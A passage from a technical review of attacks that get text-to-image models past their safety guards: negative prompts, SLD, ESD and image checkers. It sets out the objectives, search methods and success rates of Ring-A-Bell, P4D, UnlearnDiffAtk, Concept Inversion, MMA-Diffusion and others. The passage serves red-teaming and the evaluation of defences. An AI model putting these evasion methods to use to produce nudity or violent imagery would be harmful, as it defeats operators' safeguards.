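Hsu and colleagues took 95 nudity prompts and 250 violence prompts from I2P and generated one image per prompt from a fixed random start. They chose nudity prompts with a nudity percentage above 50% in I2P and violence prompts that I2P labels as harmful. They used NudeNet to detect nudity, defined as exposed genitals, anuses or female breasts, and Q16 to detect violence. The negative prompt for nudity listed six words, such as "naked" and "topless", and the one for violence listed eight terms, including "blood". All the models were 2022 versions of Stable Diffusion, with guards from 2022 and 2023.

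| Guard | Nudity, original prompts | Nudity, Ring-A-Bell | Violence, original prompts | Violence, Ring-A-Bell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.63% | 93.68% | 60.4% | 96.4% |
| Negative prompt | 4.21% | 34.74% | 28% | 80% |
| SLD Medium | 30.53% | 91.58% | 34% | 76.4% |
| SLD Strong | 12.63% | 61.05% | 20.8% | 50% |
| SLD Max | 2.11% | 42.11% | 16% | 19.2% |
| ESD | 12.63% | 35.79% | 42.4% | 54% |

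For nudity, the number of unsafe images out of 95 rose sharply under every guard, from 2 to 40 with SLD at Max, from 4 to 33 with the negative prompt, and from 12 to 34 with ESD. With so few images, the three final counts are too close to rank. ESD, which edits the model's weights, ended about level with the negative prompt.

The unguarded model also produced far more nudity and violence with the new prompts, so part of the increase comes from the prompts being more explicit. Dividing each guarded rate by the unguarded rate for the same prompts roughly corrects for this. After this correction, the guards were still worse at blocking nudity with the new prompts. SLD Max went from 4% of the unguarded rate with the original prompts to 45% with Ring-A-Bell, the negative prompt from 8% to 37%, and ESD from 24% to 38%.

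The results for violence were different. The share that got past the negative prompt rose from 46% to 83%, but the share fell from 26% to 20% for SLD Max and from 70% to 56% for ESD. The attack's success rates against SLD Max and ESD rose, from 16% to 19.2% and from 42.4% to 54%, but this is not evidence that the prompts evaded them, because both blocked a larger share of the violence than before.

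SLD at Medium gave almost no protection against nudity, since the success rate was only two points below the unguarded model's. SLD's gate could explain this, because adding a large multiple of the concept vector could plausibly raise predictions enough to shut it. But Max, which held up better, differs from Medium in warm-up and momentum as well as threshold, so success rates alone can't show which setting made the difference.

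It is harder to explain why the negative prompt failed so badly on violence while SLD Max did not. The unsafe text included "blood", so omitting blood can't be the reason. SLD Max can push about twice as hard as a negative prompt once its momentum builds up, but that should have helped against nudity too, where it did no better than the negative prompt. Differences between the unsafe texts might also matter.

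The team repeated the test with Stable Diffusion's safety checker, which screens finished images. Ring-A-Bell's rate for nudity fell from 34.74% to 8.42% under the negative prompt and from 42.11% to 7.37% under SLD Max. For violence it fell only from 80% to 68% under the negative prompt. An image filter is therefore a useful second layer against nudity, but this one missed most of the violent images.

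### Counting several tries

Hsu and colleagues also report a "union" rate. They made three prompts from each original, using three configurations of the attack, and counted a success if any of the three produced an unsafe image. These rates are much higher. For nudity, the union rate was 49.47% against the negative prompt, 57.89% against SLD Max and 100% against SLD Medium. For violence, it was 40.4% against SLD Max, 86% against ESD and 94.8% against the negative prompt.

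The original prompts had only one try each, so the difference between 2.11% and 57.89% reflects both the attack and two extra tries. The extra tries can have the larger effect. If three prompts each had an independent 54% chance of defeating ESD, at least one would succeed about 90% of the time, slightly more than the 86% the team measured.

Ziv and Sharif (2026), in *Haste Makes Waste?*, show how much generating several images per prompt raises the chance of nudity without any attack. They used ESD to erase nudity from SD3.5 Turbo, a fast recent model, then ran 1,000 unoptimised explicit prompts through it. With one image per prompt, NudeNet flagged 15% of the images. With five images per prompt, each from a different random start, NudeNet flagged at least one image for 37% of the prompts.

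Real attackers can try more than once, so a union rate may be closer to the practical risk than a single-try rate. But it needs a baseline with the same number of tries, and there is no such baseline here for the original prompts.

### Violence is a looser concept than nudity

The team also varied the number of prompt pairs used to compute the concept vector. For nudity, going from 10 pairs to 50 raised the success rate from 24.21% to 42.11% against SLD Max and from 25.26% to 35.79% against ESD. It made little difference against the negative prompt.

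For violence, the first 20 pairs were all about blood. A vector made from them evaded the negative prompt 89.2% of the time, SLD Medium 87.6% and ESD 66%. After the researchers added ten pairs about firearms and robbery, these rates dropped to 80%, 76.4% and 54%, while the rate against SLD Max stayed at about 19%.

A likely reason is that violence covers several things that look quite different. The difference between a bleeding man and a healthy one may not point the same way as the difference between a robber and a shopper, and their average may represent neither well. Pairs about nudity vary less, so adding more mostly refines the same direction. Hsu and colleagues emphasise the detector instead. Q16 recognises blood easily, so a vector made only from pairs about blood produces images it is more likely to flag. Both explanations fit the data, because the extra pairs changed both what the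 pictures showed and how easily Q16 could detect it.

The paper concludes that more pairs make the attack stronger. The nudity results mostly support this, but the violence results suggest that it matters more whether the pairs describe the same thing than how many there are.

### How far the rates depend on the search

Hsu and colleagues compared their genetic algorithm with PeZ, an earlier method that uses gradients to find words matching a target embedding. For nudity, switching to PeZ raised the attack's success rate against the negative prompt from 34.74% to 56.84% and lowered it against ESD from 35.79% to 11.58%. The two defenses failed about equally often against the genetic algorithm, but the negative prompt failed about five times as often as ESD against PeZ. Changing only the length of the adversarial prompts varied the success rate against the negative prompt from roughly 18% to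 35%.

These figures are better read as lower limits. They show that someone who knows nothing about the guard can still get past it fairly often, which is worrying enough for an operator who relies on the guard alone. A guard's worst-case failure rate remains unknown, because the search never used the guarded model's response to improve a prompt. For the same reason, a low rate is weak evidence of safety. ESD's 11.58% under PeZ would have looked reassuring if the team had tried no other attack.

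An unsafe image may also not be the one the attacker wanted. Komaei Koma and colleagues ran Ring-A-Bell on five weight-edited versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4, starting from the 200 I2P prompts with the most nudity. The attack sometimes brought nudity back, but its success rate was zero on all five models when they also required the image to match the original request and meet a quality threshold. Their own attack optimises for those same scores, so the stricter test favours it, but the result still shows that Ring-A-Bell's images can drift far from the starting prompt.

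### QF-Attack, the weaker baseline

Ring-A-Bell was not the first attack to use only the encoder. Zhuang, Zhang and Liu (2023), in *A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion*, found that adding five characters to a prompt could change the picture completely. Their attack, QF-Attack, looks for an altered prompt $x'$ whose embedding is as unlike the original's as possible:

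$$\min_{x'}\;\cos\left(f(x),\,f(x')\right)$$

A targeted version applies the same objective only to the embedding dimensions that change consistently when a chosen phrase is present. In one example, it removed the young man from a picture of a snake and a young man.

Hsu and colleagues adapted the targeted version of QF-Attack as a baseline, having it remove words about clothing, or about peace and safety. It barely changed most of the nudity and violence rates. Against the negative prompt, nudity rose from 4.21% to 5.26% and violence fell from 28% to 24.8%. Against SLD Max, nudity rose from 2.11% to 9.47% and violence fell from 16% to 14.8%. The exception was violence under ESD, where QF-Attack reached 56%, two percentage points more than Ring-A-Bell.

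This is weak evidence about encoder-only attacks in general, because Zhuang and colleagues designed theirs to remove content from an image. Moving an embedding away from "clothed" doesn't necessarily move it towards "nude", and five characters can add little new content. Ring-A-Bell moves towards a definite target, which is probably the more important difference.

### Jailbreaking Prompt Attack

*Jailbreaking Prompt Attack* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2024) also uses a concept vector, but builds it from pairs of opposite words, such as "clothed" and "nude", instead of whole sentences. It also changes the search, keeping the user's prompt and optimising a few extra tokens in front of it so that the embedding of the full prompt points in the same direction as the target embedding. The search uses gradients and excludes a list of sensitive words. In the paper's tests, it took under 7 minutes per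 prompt, compared with about an hour for Ring-A-Bell.

They tested it on 142 nudity prompts from I2P. They used the union version of Ring-A-Bell, and their NudeNet criterion also counted exposed buttocks, so their rates are not directly comparable with those of Hsu and colleagues.

| Guard | No attack | Random strings | Ring-A-Bell, union | Jailbreaking Prompt Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative prompt | 12.09% | 33.33% | 56.97% | 64.79% |
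| SLD Medium | 26.76% | 75.35% | 87.65% | 90.85% |
| SLD Max | 3.79% | 48.59% | 57.57% | 62.04% |
| ESD | 10.56% | 38.03% | 53.30% | 67.16% |

The new attack beat Ring-A-Bell under all four guards, but the results for random strings are the most surprising. Random characters raised the rate under SLD Max from 3.79% to 48.59%, and the optimised attack added only another 13 points. A single random string is unlikely to do this. Ma and colleagues list an average attack time of 29 minutes per prompt for the random strings, which suggests that their software tried many of them and counted any success. If so, repeated tries again explain much of the gap between "no attack" and the other columns. The concept vector seems to matter more against the negative prompt and ESD, where the optimised attack beat random strings by about 30 points.

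Other results in the paper also suggest a smaller role for the concept vector. The success rate stayed between 59% and 68% across six strengths of the vector, with no clear trend. The researchers also replaced CLIP with two encoders trained only on text, and conclude that the attack works with any encoder. The rate fell from 67% with CLIP to 49% with T5 and 41% with BERT. The 67% matches their result for ESD, where random strings reached 38%, so the BERT version may have gained almost nothing from its vector.

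For violence, Ma and colleagues report a union rate of 91% for Ring-A-Bell against SLD Max. Hsu and colleagues had measured 40% for the same attack and guard, even though the rates without an attack were similar, at 20% and 16%. Ma and colleagues used 90 prompts chosen for extreme violence, but it is unclear whether that explains the gap. They also report that their own attack is less effective when it starts from entirely safe prompts instead of prompts from I2P.

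### Newer image models

Many recent models use T5, a language encoder, alongside or instead of CLIP, and the concept vector may not work with T5. Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Erased, But Not Forgotten*, computed a vector for nudity from the 50 prompt pairs that the Ring-A-Bell team released, and looked up the closest words in each encoder's vocabulary. They found words like "nude" and "topless" in CLIP, but "matter", "taking" and "leader" in T5. They attribute the difference to T5 representing whole sentences, whereas CLIP is sensitive to single words.

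Jiang and colleagues tested Ring-A-Bell on an unmodified Flux.1, a model from 2024. They found nudity in 44.04% of images from the original prompts and in 40.36% with a single Ring-A-Bell try. The union version reached 65.14%, but with three tries. For violence, a single try did raise the rate, from 65.53% to 75.74%.

Two 2026 tests of Ring-A-Bell give very different success rates. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* adapted the attack and reports rates of 28.43% on unguarded Flux and 58.08% on unguarded Stable Diffusion 3.5. Ziv and Sharif measured between 72.6% and 84.7% on three unguarded models that need only a few steps, two of them from the Flux family. Neither test isolates the attack's effect, because both compare versions of a model rather than original and altered prompts. Ring-A-Bell prompts often contain openly sexual words, and a model may be responding to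 those.

None of the three papers tested the attack against negative guidance. Such a test would not be straightforward with some of the fastest models. Ziv and Sharif explain that SD3.5 Turbo and FLUX Schnell learn to imitate classifier-free guidance during training and then run without it. These models make no separate prediction for the empty text that a negative prompt would normally replace, so an operator would first have to add a second prediction at every step, slowing generation.

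## Prompts optimised against the guarded model

Ring-A-Bell searches for prompts without running the guarded model. White-box attacks run that model throughout the search and use its gradients to improve the prompt. Their success rate depends heavily on how well the search works.

### Matching an unguarded model

The standard example is P4D, which comes from Chin, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting4Debugging*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML. It begins with a prompt $P$ that makes ordinary Stable Diffusion produce, say, nudity. The software generates that picture, compresses it to a latent and adds the amount of noise that belongs to a randomly chosen step $t$. It then gives the same noisy latent $z_t$ to the unguarded model with the original prompt and to the guarded model with a new prompt $P^*$, and compares their noise predictions:

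$$L = \lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t, P, t) - \epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t, P^*, t) \rVert^2$$

Here $\theta$ is the unguarded model and $\theta'$ is the guarded one. Both stay frozen, and only $P^*$ changes. If the two predictions agreed at every step, both models would remove the same noise and finish with the same picture. For SLD or a negative prompt, the guarded prediction already includes the guidance.

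The formula for a negative prompt shows what a perfect match would require. If both models use classifier-free guidance at scale $s_g$, setting the two guided results equal gives

$$\epsilon_{P^*} = \epsilon_P + \frac{s_g - 1}{s_g}\,(\epsilon_S - \epsilon_\varnothing)$$

To reproduce the original picture exactly, the new prompt must have the same effect as the harmful prompt and also add about 87% of the unsafe direction, at the default scale of 7.5, to offset what the guard subtracts. For SLD at its cap, without momentum, it must add all of that direction. A real attack can succeed with less, since a picture can be unsafe without matching the original.

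Hsu and colleagues derived nearly the same objective before they turned to the encoder-only version of Ring-A-Bell. They wanted the two models to be about equally likely to pass through the same series of partly denoised pictures. To achieve this they minimised the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Each denoising step follows a bell curve centred on the network's prediction, so the divergence reduces to squared differences between noise predictions, summed over all steps:

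$$L_{\text{white}} = \sum_{t}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \rho\,(\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t, \tilde{c}, t)) \rVert^2$$

where $c$ is the harmful concept, $\tilde{c}$ its adversarial replacement and $\rho$ a weight. P4D is the special case that samples one step at a time instead of adding them all up. Hsu and colleagues also list the drawbacks. The attacker needs both a guarded and an unguarded model, the two must have similar architectures for the comparison to make sense, and estimating the average may take many samples.

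P4D uses the technique from PeZ to turn the optimised embedding into words. It keeps a continuous embedding for each position in the prompt, and at each update it looks up the nearest real token in the vocabulary. It calculates the loss and gradient for the real tokens, then applies the gradient to the continuous embeddings. Small changes accumulate until a different token becomes the nearest one. One version, P4D-N, writes a prompt of fixed length from scratch, and the other, P4D-K, inserts new tokens between the words of the original prompt.

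### How often P4D succeeded

Chin and colleagues started from 854 nudity-related prompts in I2P and generated three images for each. They kept a prompt only if the unguarded model produced nudity at least once and the guarded model never did, so every guard began with a failure rate of zero. After the search, they generated three images from each new prompt and counted the prompt as a success if any image contained nudity.

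| Prompts | ESD | SLD Strong | SLD Max | Negative prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens only | 0.95% | 10.55% | 8.21% | 2.64% |
| Random tokens inserted in the original | 14.13% | 23.12% | 22.94% | 18.24% |
| Original words shuffled | 11.36% | 21.96% | 27.74% | 11.44% |
| P4D-N | 50.65% | 34.03% | 25.67% | 25.44% |
| P4D-K | 47.19% | 37.84% | 38.69% | 20.36% |
| P4D-N or P4D-K | 66.58% | 55.29% | 52.66% | 40.98% |

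The paper's claim that around half of the prompts considered safe can be turned into unsafe ones matches the bottom row, where each original prompt gets two attacks and six images. Some of the simpler methods also did surprisingly well. Shuffling the words defeated SLD Max on 28% of the prompts it had handled, slightly more than P4D-N did. Against the negative prompt, P4D-K was only two points better than inserting random tokens. But the random prompts produced more false alarms. People who checked the flagged images rejected up to 39% of those from random tokens, compared with about 1% to 8% of P4D's.

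ESD, the weight-edited model, kept the most prompts safe after both attacks, even though it has the highest failure rate in the bottom row. The percentages in that row refer to different sets of prompts. ESD had handled 361 prompts before the attack, SLD Max 204 and SLD Strong 112, so ESD's set included many that had already defeated SLD. Applying the failure rates to these totals leaves about 121 prompts safe under ESD, 97 under SLD Max and 50 under SLD Strong.

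The negative prompt's low rate has a different problem, because that guard ran on Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers had filtered its training images for unsafe content, while the others ran on version 1.4. In *To Generate or Not?*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023) found a large difference between the two versions when they tested Forget-Me-Not, another method of editing weights. Nudity prompts optimised against ESD succeeded 82% to 84% of the time when Forget-Me-Not was applied to version 1.4, but only 39% to 41% on version 2.0. Some of the negative prompt's apparent strength in P4D's test may therefore come from the underlying model.

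### Information obfuscation

Chin and colleagues then repeated the search with the safety guidance switched off and turned it back on to test the finished prompts. The attack's success rate rose in all six comparisons, even though the search no longer took account of the guidance.

| Guard | P4D-N, guidance on in search | P4D-N, off in search | P4D-K, guidance on in search | P4D-K, off in search |
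|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLD Max | 25.67% | 40.98% | 38.69% | 39.11% |
| SLD Strong | 34.03% | 50.25% | 37.84% | 42.79% |
| Negative prompt | 25.44% | 27.93% | 20.36% | 32.46% |

They call this "information obfuscation". The paper describes the guidance as a text filter, which is confusing because it doesn't block any words. They ran the search without the unsafe text or the correction based on it.

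SLD without its guidance is Stable Diffusion 1.4. When P4D optimises a prompt with the guidance off, both halves of its loss use the same network, and the original prompt would already be a perfect solution. The loss contains no information about the guard, so the search can only look for other wordings that have roughly the same effect on an unguarded model. Many of those wordings still got past SLD Max, and they did so more often than wordings optimised with the guidance on.

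Successful P4D-N prompts usually worked from other random starts too. When the team tried each one with ten new starts, the prompts produced nudity an average of 9.6 times out of ten under SLD Max, 9.8 under SLD Strong, 7.7 under the negative prompt and 7.4 under ESD.

Chin and colleagues suggest that the guidance limits which embeddings the search can explore. They compare this with "obfuscated gradients", a problem that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described in 2018 for image classifiers. Some defences appeared to stop attacks only because they made the gradient useless for finding adversarial images, and other searches still found them. Here, too, an attack with less access to the defence did better than one with more, which is one warning sign of this problem.

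SLD's formula suggests two ways its guidance could make the gradient misleading. Once an element has reached the cap, the gradient of the safety strength is zero, so it doesn't show that a slightly larger prediction would shut the gate and remove the correction. This explanation fits SLD Strong better than SLD Max, whose gate is nearly always open. Momentum could matter for both, because P4D's loss uses one step in isolation and the search may be working against weaker guidance than the test applies. The paper didn't test either explanation. Neither can be the full explanation, because a negative prompt has no gate or momentum and P4D-K still gained 12 points against it.

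A low attack success rate for a guided sampler is therefore weak evidence of robustness if the researchers searched only with guidance on. At a minimum, they should repeat the search with guidance off and report the higher figure, though even that may not be enough. When Chin and colleagues combined P4D-N results from three prompt lengths, with guidance off during the search, the success rate reached 60% against the negative prompt, 66% against SLD Max and 78% against SLD Strong. The rate against ESD was also 78%.

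Testing a defence only with guidance on in the search can make it look better than it is, as a small experiment in the paper shows. For each starting prompt, the team added the adversarial prompt they had found earlier to the negative prompt, then ran P4D again. With guidance on in the search, P4D-K's success rate fell by half, from 20.36% to 10.05%. With guidance off, it fell from 32.46% to 23.44%, which is still higher than the 20.36% measured with guidance on before the defence was added. The defence also had an advantage that no real operator would have, because it used an adversarial prompt already found for the same starting prompt.

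### Do the prompts work on other guards?

The team also tested P4D-N's successful prompts on the other guards. They had left guidance out when searching for prompts against SLD and the negative prompt.

| Found against | Works on ESD | Works on SLD Strong | Works on SLD Max | Works on negative prompt | Works with no guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | – | 96.94% | 94.90% | 62.24% | 81.12% |
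| SLD Strong | 19.30% | – | 71.93% | 17.54% | 47.37% |
| SLD Max | 17.78% | 83.33% | – | 31.11% | 55.56% |
| Negative prompt | 41.27% | 71.43% | 71.43% | – | 90.48% |

Of the prompts that evaded ESD, 94.90% also evaded SLD Max, but only 17.78% of those that evaded SLD Max also evaded ESD. Part of this gap comes from the choice of starting prompts. ESD's set had 361 and SLD Max's had 204, so at least 157 of ESD's starting prompts had evaded SLD Max before optimisation, and it isn't surprising that their optimised versions did too.

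Testing a guard only with recorded prompts can make it look safer than it is. Prompts found against SLD Max succeeded against ESD 17.78% of the time, so a researcher who tested ESD with only those prompts might conclude that it is fairly safe. But P4D-N succeeded 51% of the time when it attacked ESD directly. The negative prompt also looks safer against some recorded prompts, since those found against SLD Strong succeeded 18% of the time, compared with 28% for a direct P4D-N attack.

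The last column shows that only 56% of the prompts that made SLD Max produce nudity also did so with no guard. In the other cases, the guidance seems to have helped create the content it was supposed to remove, much as a negative prompt for glasses could add glasses to a picture when applied too early. False alarms are too rare to account for a gap of this size, and the paper doesn't explain it.

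Of the prompts P4D-N found, 37% evaded all four guards. The team later tried the equivalent P4D-K prompts on commercial services.

### Using the guarded model as its own classifier

P4D has to run an unguarded model alongside the guarded one. Zhang and colleagues removed this requirement with UnlearnDiffAtk, which relies on the fact that a diffusion model can also classify pictures. To do this, the software adds known noise to a picture and has the network predict the noise several times, each time with a different text. The text that gives the smallest error is the best description of the picture. If all the texts are equally likely beforehand, the probability of text $c_i$ for picture $x$ is

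$$p(c_i \mid x) = \frac{\exp\left(-\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t \mid c_i)\rVert^2\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(-\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t \mid c_j)\rVert^2\right)}$$

With an average error of 1 for "a church" and 3 for "a boat", for example, the probability of "a church" is about 88%.

The attacker chooses a target picture $x_{\text{tgt}}$ that shows the unwanted content and looks for the prompt $c'$ that the guarded model would consider its most probable description. Calculating the full fraction would mean choosing a list of competing texts and running the network for all of them. Zhang and colleagues avoid this with an upper bound that separates the part depending on $c'$ from the rest. What remains is

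$$\min_{c'}\;\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_{\text{tgt},t} \mid c')\rVert^2$$

where $\theta^*$ is the guarded model. If there are only two possible classes, the simplification loses nothing. The expression is the same error that Stable Diffusion's developers minimised in training, except that they adjusted the weights and the attacker adjusts the prompt.

The target picture can come from a different version of Stable Diffusion than the attacked model. When the team attacked an ESD model based on version 1.4, the success rate for nudity was 73.94% with target pictures from version 2.1 and 76.05% with pictures from version 1.4.

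UnlearnDiffAtk places a few optimised tokens in front of the original prompt. Zhang and colleagues tested it and P4D on 142 nudity, 756 violence and 727 illegal-activity prompts from I2P.

| Guard | Nudity, P4D | Nudity, UnlearnDiffAtk | Violence, P4D | Violence, UnlearnDiffAtk | Illegal activity, P4D | Illegal activity, UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLD Max | 77.46% | 82.39% | 62.43% | 62.57% | 81.98% | 82.81% |
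| ESD | 69.71% | 76.05% | 80.56% | 80.82% | 85.83% | 85.01% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 97.89% | 97.89% | 85.85% | 84.13% | 88.03% | 86.66% |

The two attacks are about equally strong, but UnlearnDiffAtk took roughly a quarter less time. SLD Max was a little worse than ESD at resisting nudity and clearly better at resisting violence. The same was true against Ring-A-Bell.

These rates look higher than those Chin and colleagues reported, partly because they include prompts that needed no attack. ESD produced nudity for 20.42% of the original prompts. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on about 70% of the rest, close to the 67% for P4D's two versions combined.

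Random text again accounts for much of the success. With 40 tries per prompt, matching the number of optimisation steps, random tokens defeated ESD 57.75% of the time, so the gradient added only 18 percentage points. Changing the random start instead succeeded in an average of 14.01% of tries, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 40 tries could be much higher.

UnlearnDiffAtk's published objective has no term for guidance, and SLD doesn't alter the network. If the objective is applied as written, the search therefore runs on ordinary Stable Diffusion, as in P4D with guidance off. The 82% result on SLD would then be further evidence that an attacker can beat SLD Max without optimising against its guidance.

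The choice of objective may matter less than the details of the search. One of Chin and colleagues' baselines had used almost the same objective as UnlearnDiffAtk, but it defeated ESD on 27% of prompts, about half P4D-N's rate. Zhang and colleagues found UnlearnDiffAtk slightly stronger than P4D. However, the baseline generated its prompts from scratch, while UnlearnDiffAtk kept the original prompt.

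### Attacks with embeddings instead of words

An attacker who can feed an embedding directly into the model doesn't have to find real words. Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* with an attack called Concept Inversion. It adapts textual inversion, which teaches a frozen model a new "word" by finding the embedding that best reproduces a few example pictures. A website's user can't type such an embedding, so the attack is best seen as a test of what the guarded model can still produce.

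Standard textual inversion worked on the five weight-edited models tested but failed against a negative prompt. It looks for an embedding that has the same effect as the concept's name, so if the negative prompt is also the concept's name, $\epsilon_p$ equals $\epsilon_S$ and the guided result is $\epsilon_S + s_g(\epsilon_S - \epsilon_S)$, which is just $\epsilon_S$. The concept then appears at strength 1 instead of 7.5.

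Pham and colleagues therefore changed the objective so that the prediction with the negative prompt would equal the normal guided prediction for the concept. To achieve this at the default scale, the new embedding needs about 1.87 times the effect of the concept's own name. The search evidently came close to meeting this objective. The table gives the share of images in which a classifier recognised the concept, before and after the attack.

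| Model | Ten kinds of object | Two celebrities |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 77.9% | 90.9% |
| Negative prompt | 28.6% → 76.2% | 44.7% → 73.2% |
| SLD Medium | 23.0% → 79.5% | 5.0% → 72.3% |
| ESD | 0.2% → 60.1% | 0.4% → 60.7% |
| UCE | 2.9% → 59.4% | 0.0% → 62.3% |

For objects, both forms of negative guidance lost essentially all their effect, while the weight-edited models still blocked some images. The two guided models had also blocked fewer before the attack. For nudity, the number of exposed body parts NudeNet detected across 4,703 images, averaged over all seven guards, rose from 26 to 171, compared with about 100 for the unguarded model with the original prompts.

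Concept Inversion worked only after the researchers had added the guidance to the search, whereas in information obfuscation, leaving the guidance out helps P4D. This difference may arise because the two attacks search for different things. Concept Inversion searches for a substitute for the concept's name, which is exactly what the negative prompt is designed to cancel. P4D searches for a prompt that reproduces one particular picture, and that prompt may have little in common with the unsafe text. No experiment has compared the two attacks directly.

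SLD Max was the hardest of the seven guards to circumvent. Pham and colleagues give no success rate for it, but they report that their attack counteracted the Weak, Medium and Strong settings under most circumstances. Max may have resisted partly because the search was limited by memory. Because of momentum, the safety term at each step depends on all earlier steps, and keeping them all would have taken too much memory. The team approximated the term from a subset of steps, and found that using more memory gave a better approximation and a stronger attack. An attacker with better hardware might therefore do better against Max too.

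### Newer attacks

White-box attacks from 2025 and 2026 that target guided samplers appear to be rare. The white-box attacks listed in an overview in *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (2026) all date from 2023 and 2024, and Komaei Koma and colleagues name P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk as examples. Researchers still test new guards with the older attacks. *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), for instance, uses Concept Inversion as its white-box test and compares its method with negative prompts and SLD.

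Attacks on weight-edited models have progressed further. *On the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Beerens, Richardson et al., 2025) keeps P4D's loss and changes only the search. Its attack, RECORD, replaces one token at a time. It uses the gradient to shortlist replacements, calculates the loss for each, and accepts the best one only if it improves on the current prompt.

On an ESD model meant to have forgotten Van Gogh's style, P4D succeeded 6.6% of the time, UnlearnDiffAtk 5.4% and RECORD 64.0%. Optimising an embedding directly, without requiring it to match real words, succeeded 99.8% of the time. For nudity under ESD, RECORD reached 70.6% and P4D 37.6%, which was lower than the 49.2% for a plain request with no attack. The test put UnlearnDiffAtk at a disadvantage, because it normally adds a few tokens to an existing prompt and here had to optimise a long one, mostly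 from scratch. But P4D and RECORD used the same loss and the same number of tokens, so most of the tenfold difference between them on Van Gogh's style must come from the search.

*ReLAPSe* (Kolton, Marzol and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to write the prompts. The reward is how much a prompt improves the edited model's noise prediction for an unsafe target picture, compared with an empty prompt. This is essentially UnlearnDiffAtk's objective, but the prompts are ordinary sentences. When trained separately for each target picture, the language model recovered nudity from ESD on 100% of the prompts, from UCE on 98.59%, and from AdvUnlearn, a model trained to resist adversarial prompts, on 93.66%. UnlearnDiffAtk's rates were 73.24%, 79.58% and 21.83%.

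Some of this improvement may come from repeated tries, since Kolton and colleagues sampled several prompts for each target and counted it as a success if any of them worked. The language model can also write prompts that are more explicit than the originals, and at least one published example is clearly more sexual than its source. Even so, AdvUnlearn's apparent robustness depended heavily on which attack the researchers used.

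Neither RECORD's nor ReLAPSe's tests included a negative prompt or SLD. The white-box success rates for those guards come from older searches, which newer methods have beaten by a wide margin on edited models. These rates therefore probably understate what a well-equipped attacker could do today.

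## Attacks that combine text with images

Many image generators accept a picture along with the prompt, such as a photograph to edit or a painting whose style the new image should copy. An attacker can also use this picture to introduce unwanted content that the operator's negative prompt may not cover.

The formula for a negative prompt shows why this could work. Suppose the software gives the uploaded picture $x$ to the network for every noise prediction. The guided result is then

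$$\epsilon_{x,\varnothing} + s_g(\epsilon_{x,p} - \epsilon_{x,\varnothing}) - (s_g - 1)(\epsilon_{x,S} - \epsilon_{x,\varnothing})$$

The last bracket is the change the unsafe text makes to the prediction when the network also receives the picture. If the picture alone steers the output towards nudity, adding the word "nudity" may hardly change the prediction, so negative guidance has little to subtract. If the software uses the picture only in the prediction for the user's prompt, negative guidance subtracts the usual unsafe direction, but anything the picture adds beyond that remains.

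Some attackers make small changes to a photograph so that an editing model adds nudity even though the written instruction is harmless. Others prompt the model with a reference picture in place of explicit words. An attacker can also leave the explicit request in the text and use the picture only to alter the output slightly, so that a safety classifier misses the explicit content.

Fooling a classifier differs from evading negative guidance, which acts while the image is forming. In a test of guidance, an attack succeeds if the detector NudeNet finds nudity, whereas an attack on a classifier succeeds if the classifier finds none in an image that a person would still call nude.

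### MMA-Diffusion's text attack

*MMA-Diffusion* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, CVPR 2024) describes one attack designed to defeat a filter that rejects prompts containing listed words, and another designed to defeat a checker that blanks out unsafe images.

The text attack begins with an explicit prompt $p_{\text{tar}}$ and looks for a replacement $p_{\text{adv}}$ whose embedding points in nearly the same direction:

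$$\max_{p_{\text{adv}}}\;\cos\left(\tau(p_{\text{tar}}),\,\tau(p_{\text{adv}})\right)$$

The search starts from random text and uses gradients to shortlist better tokens for each position, excluding listed words. It then tries a sample of the resulting prompts and keeps the best one. This attack gives the attacker more control over the picture than Ring-A-Bell does, because it tries to reproduce one particular description instead of adding a general concept to a prompt. The paper calls the setting white-box, but this objective, like Ring-A-Bell's, needs only the text encoder.

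The main test in *MMA-Diffusion* (2024) used 1,000 sexual captions from a large web collection. According to the paper's supplement, the team chose captions that triggered Stable Diffusion's safety checker until the listed words were deleted. Any unsafe image should therefore be due to the attack and not to the rest of the caption. The team scored the images with Q16, Stable Diffusion's checker and a classifier called MHSC. The table gives the average of the three, with about 1,000 sexual prompts from I2P for comparison. A prompt also had to pass the word filter to count as a success.

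| Prompts | No guard, one image | No guard, any of four | SLD Medium, one image | SLD Medium, any of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 36.58% | 61.27% | 16.42% | 33.44% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 67.54% | 83.37% | 53.37% | 76.73% |

With the I2P prompts, SLD more than halved the share of single images that were unsafe, but with the MMA-Diffusion prompts it lowered that share by only about a fifth. The team had optimised the MMA-Diffusion prompts without SLD and reused them unchanged. The same prompts made 44.84% of single images unsafe on SDXL, a larger model with an additional text encoder.

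Yang and colleagues attribute the result on SLD to its fixed list of sensitive words, many of which their prompts avoid. This is doubtful, because SLD compares noise predictions and never checks the wording. If the search perfectly reproduced the embedding of the explicit caption, SLD would treat the two prompts identically. The paper doesn't report SLD's failure rate on the original explicit captions for comparison, so the results show that SLD Medium is weak against these prompts, but not that disguising the captions made it any weaker.

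The team also tried the text attack on Midjourney and Leonardo.Ai, with ten adversarial prompts for each of 30 targets. At least one prompt worked for 83.33% of the targets on Midjourney and 90% on Leonardo.Ai. Both services screened prompts using unknown methods, so these figures are weak evidence about negative guidance.

### MMA-Diffusion's image attack

The image attack applies to editing. The user supplies a photograph, marks the area to change and writes an explicit prompt. Normally the safety checker would block the result. The attacker therefore makes small changes to the photograph, turning $x$ into $x_{\text{adv}}$, to minimise

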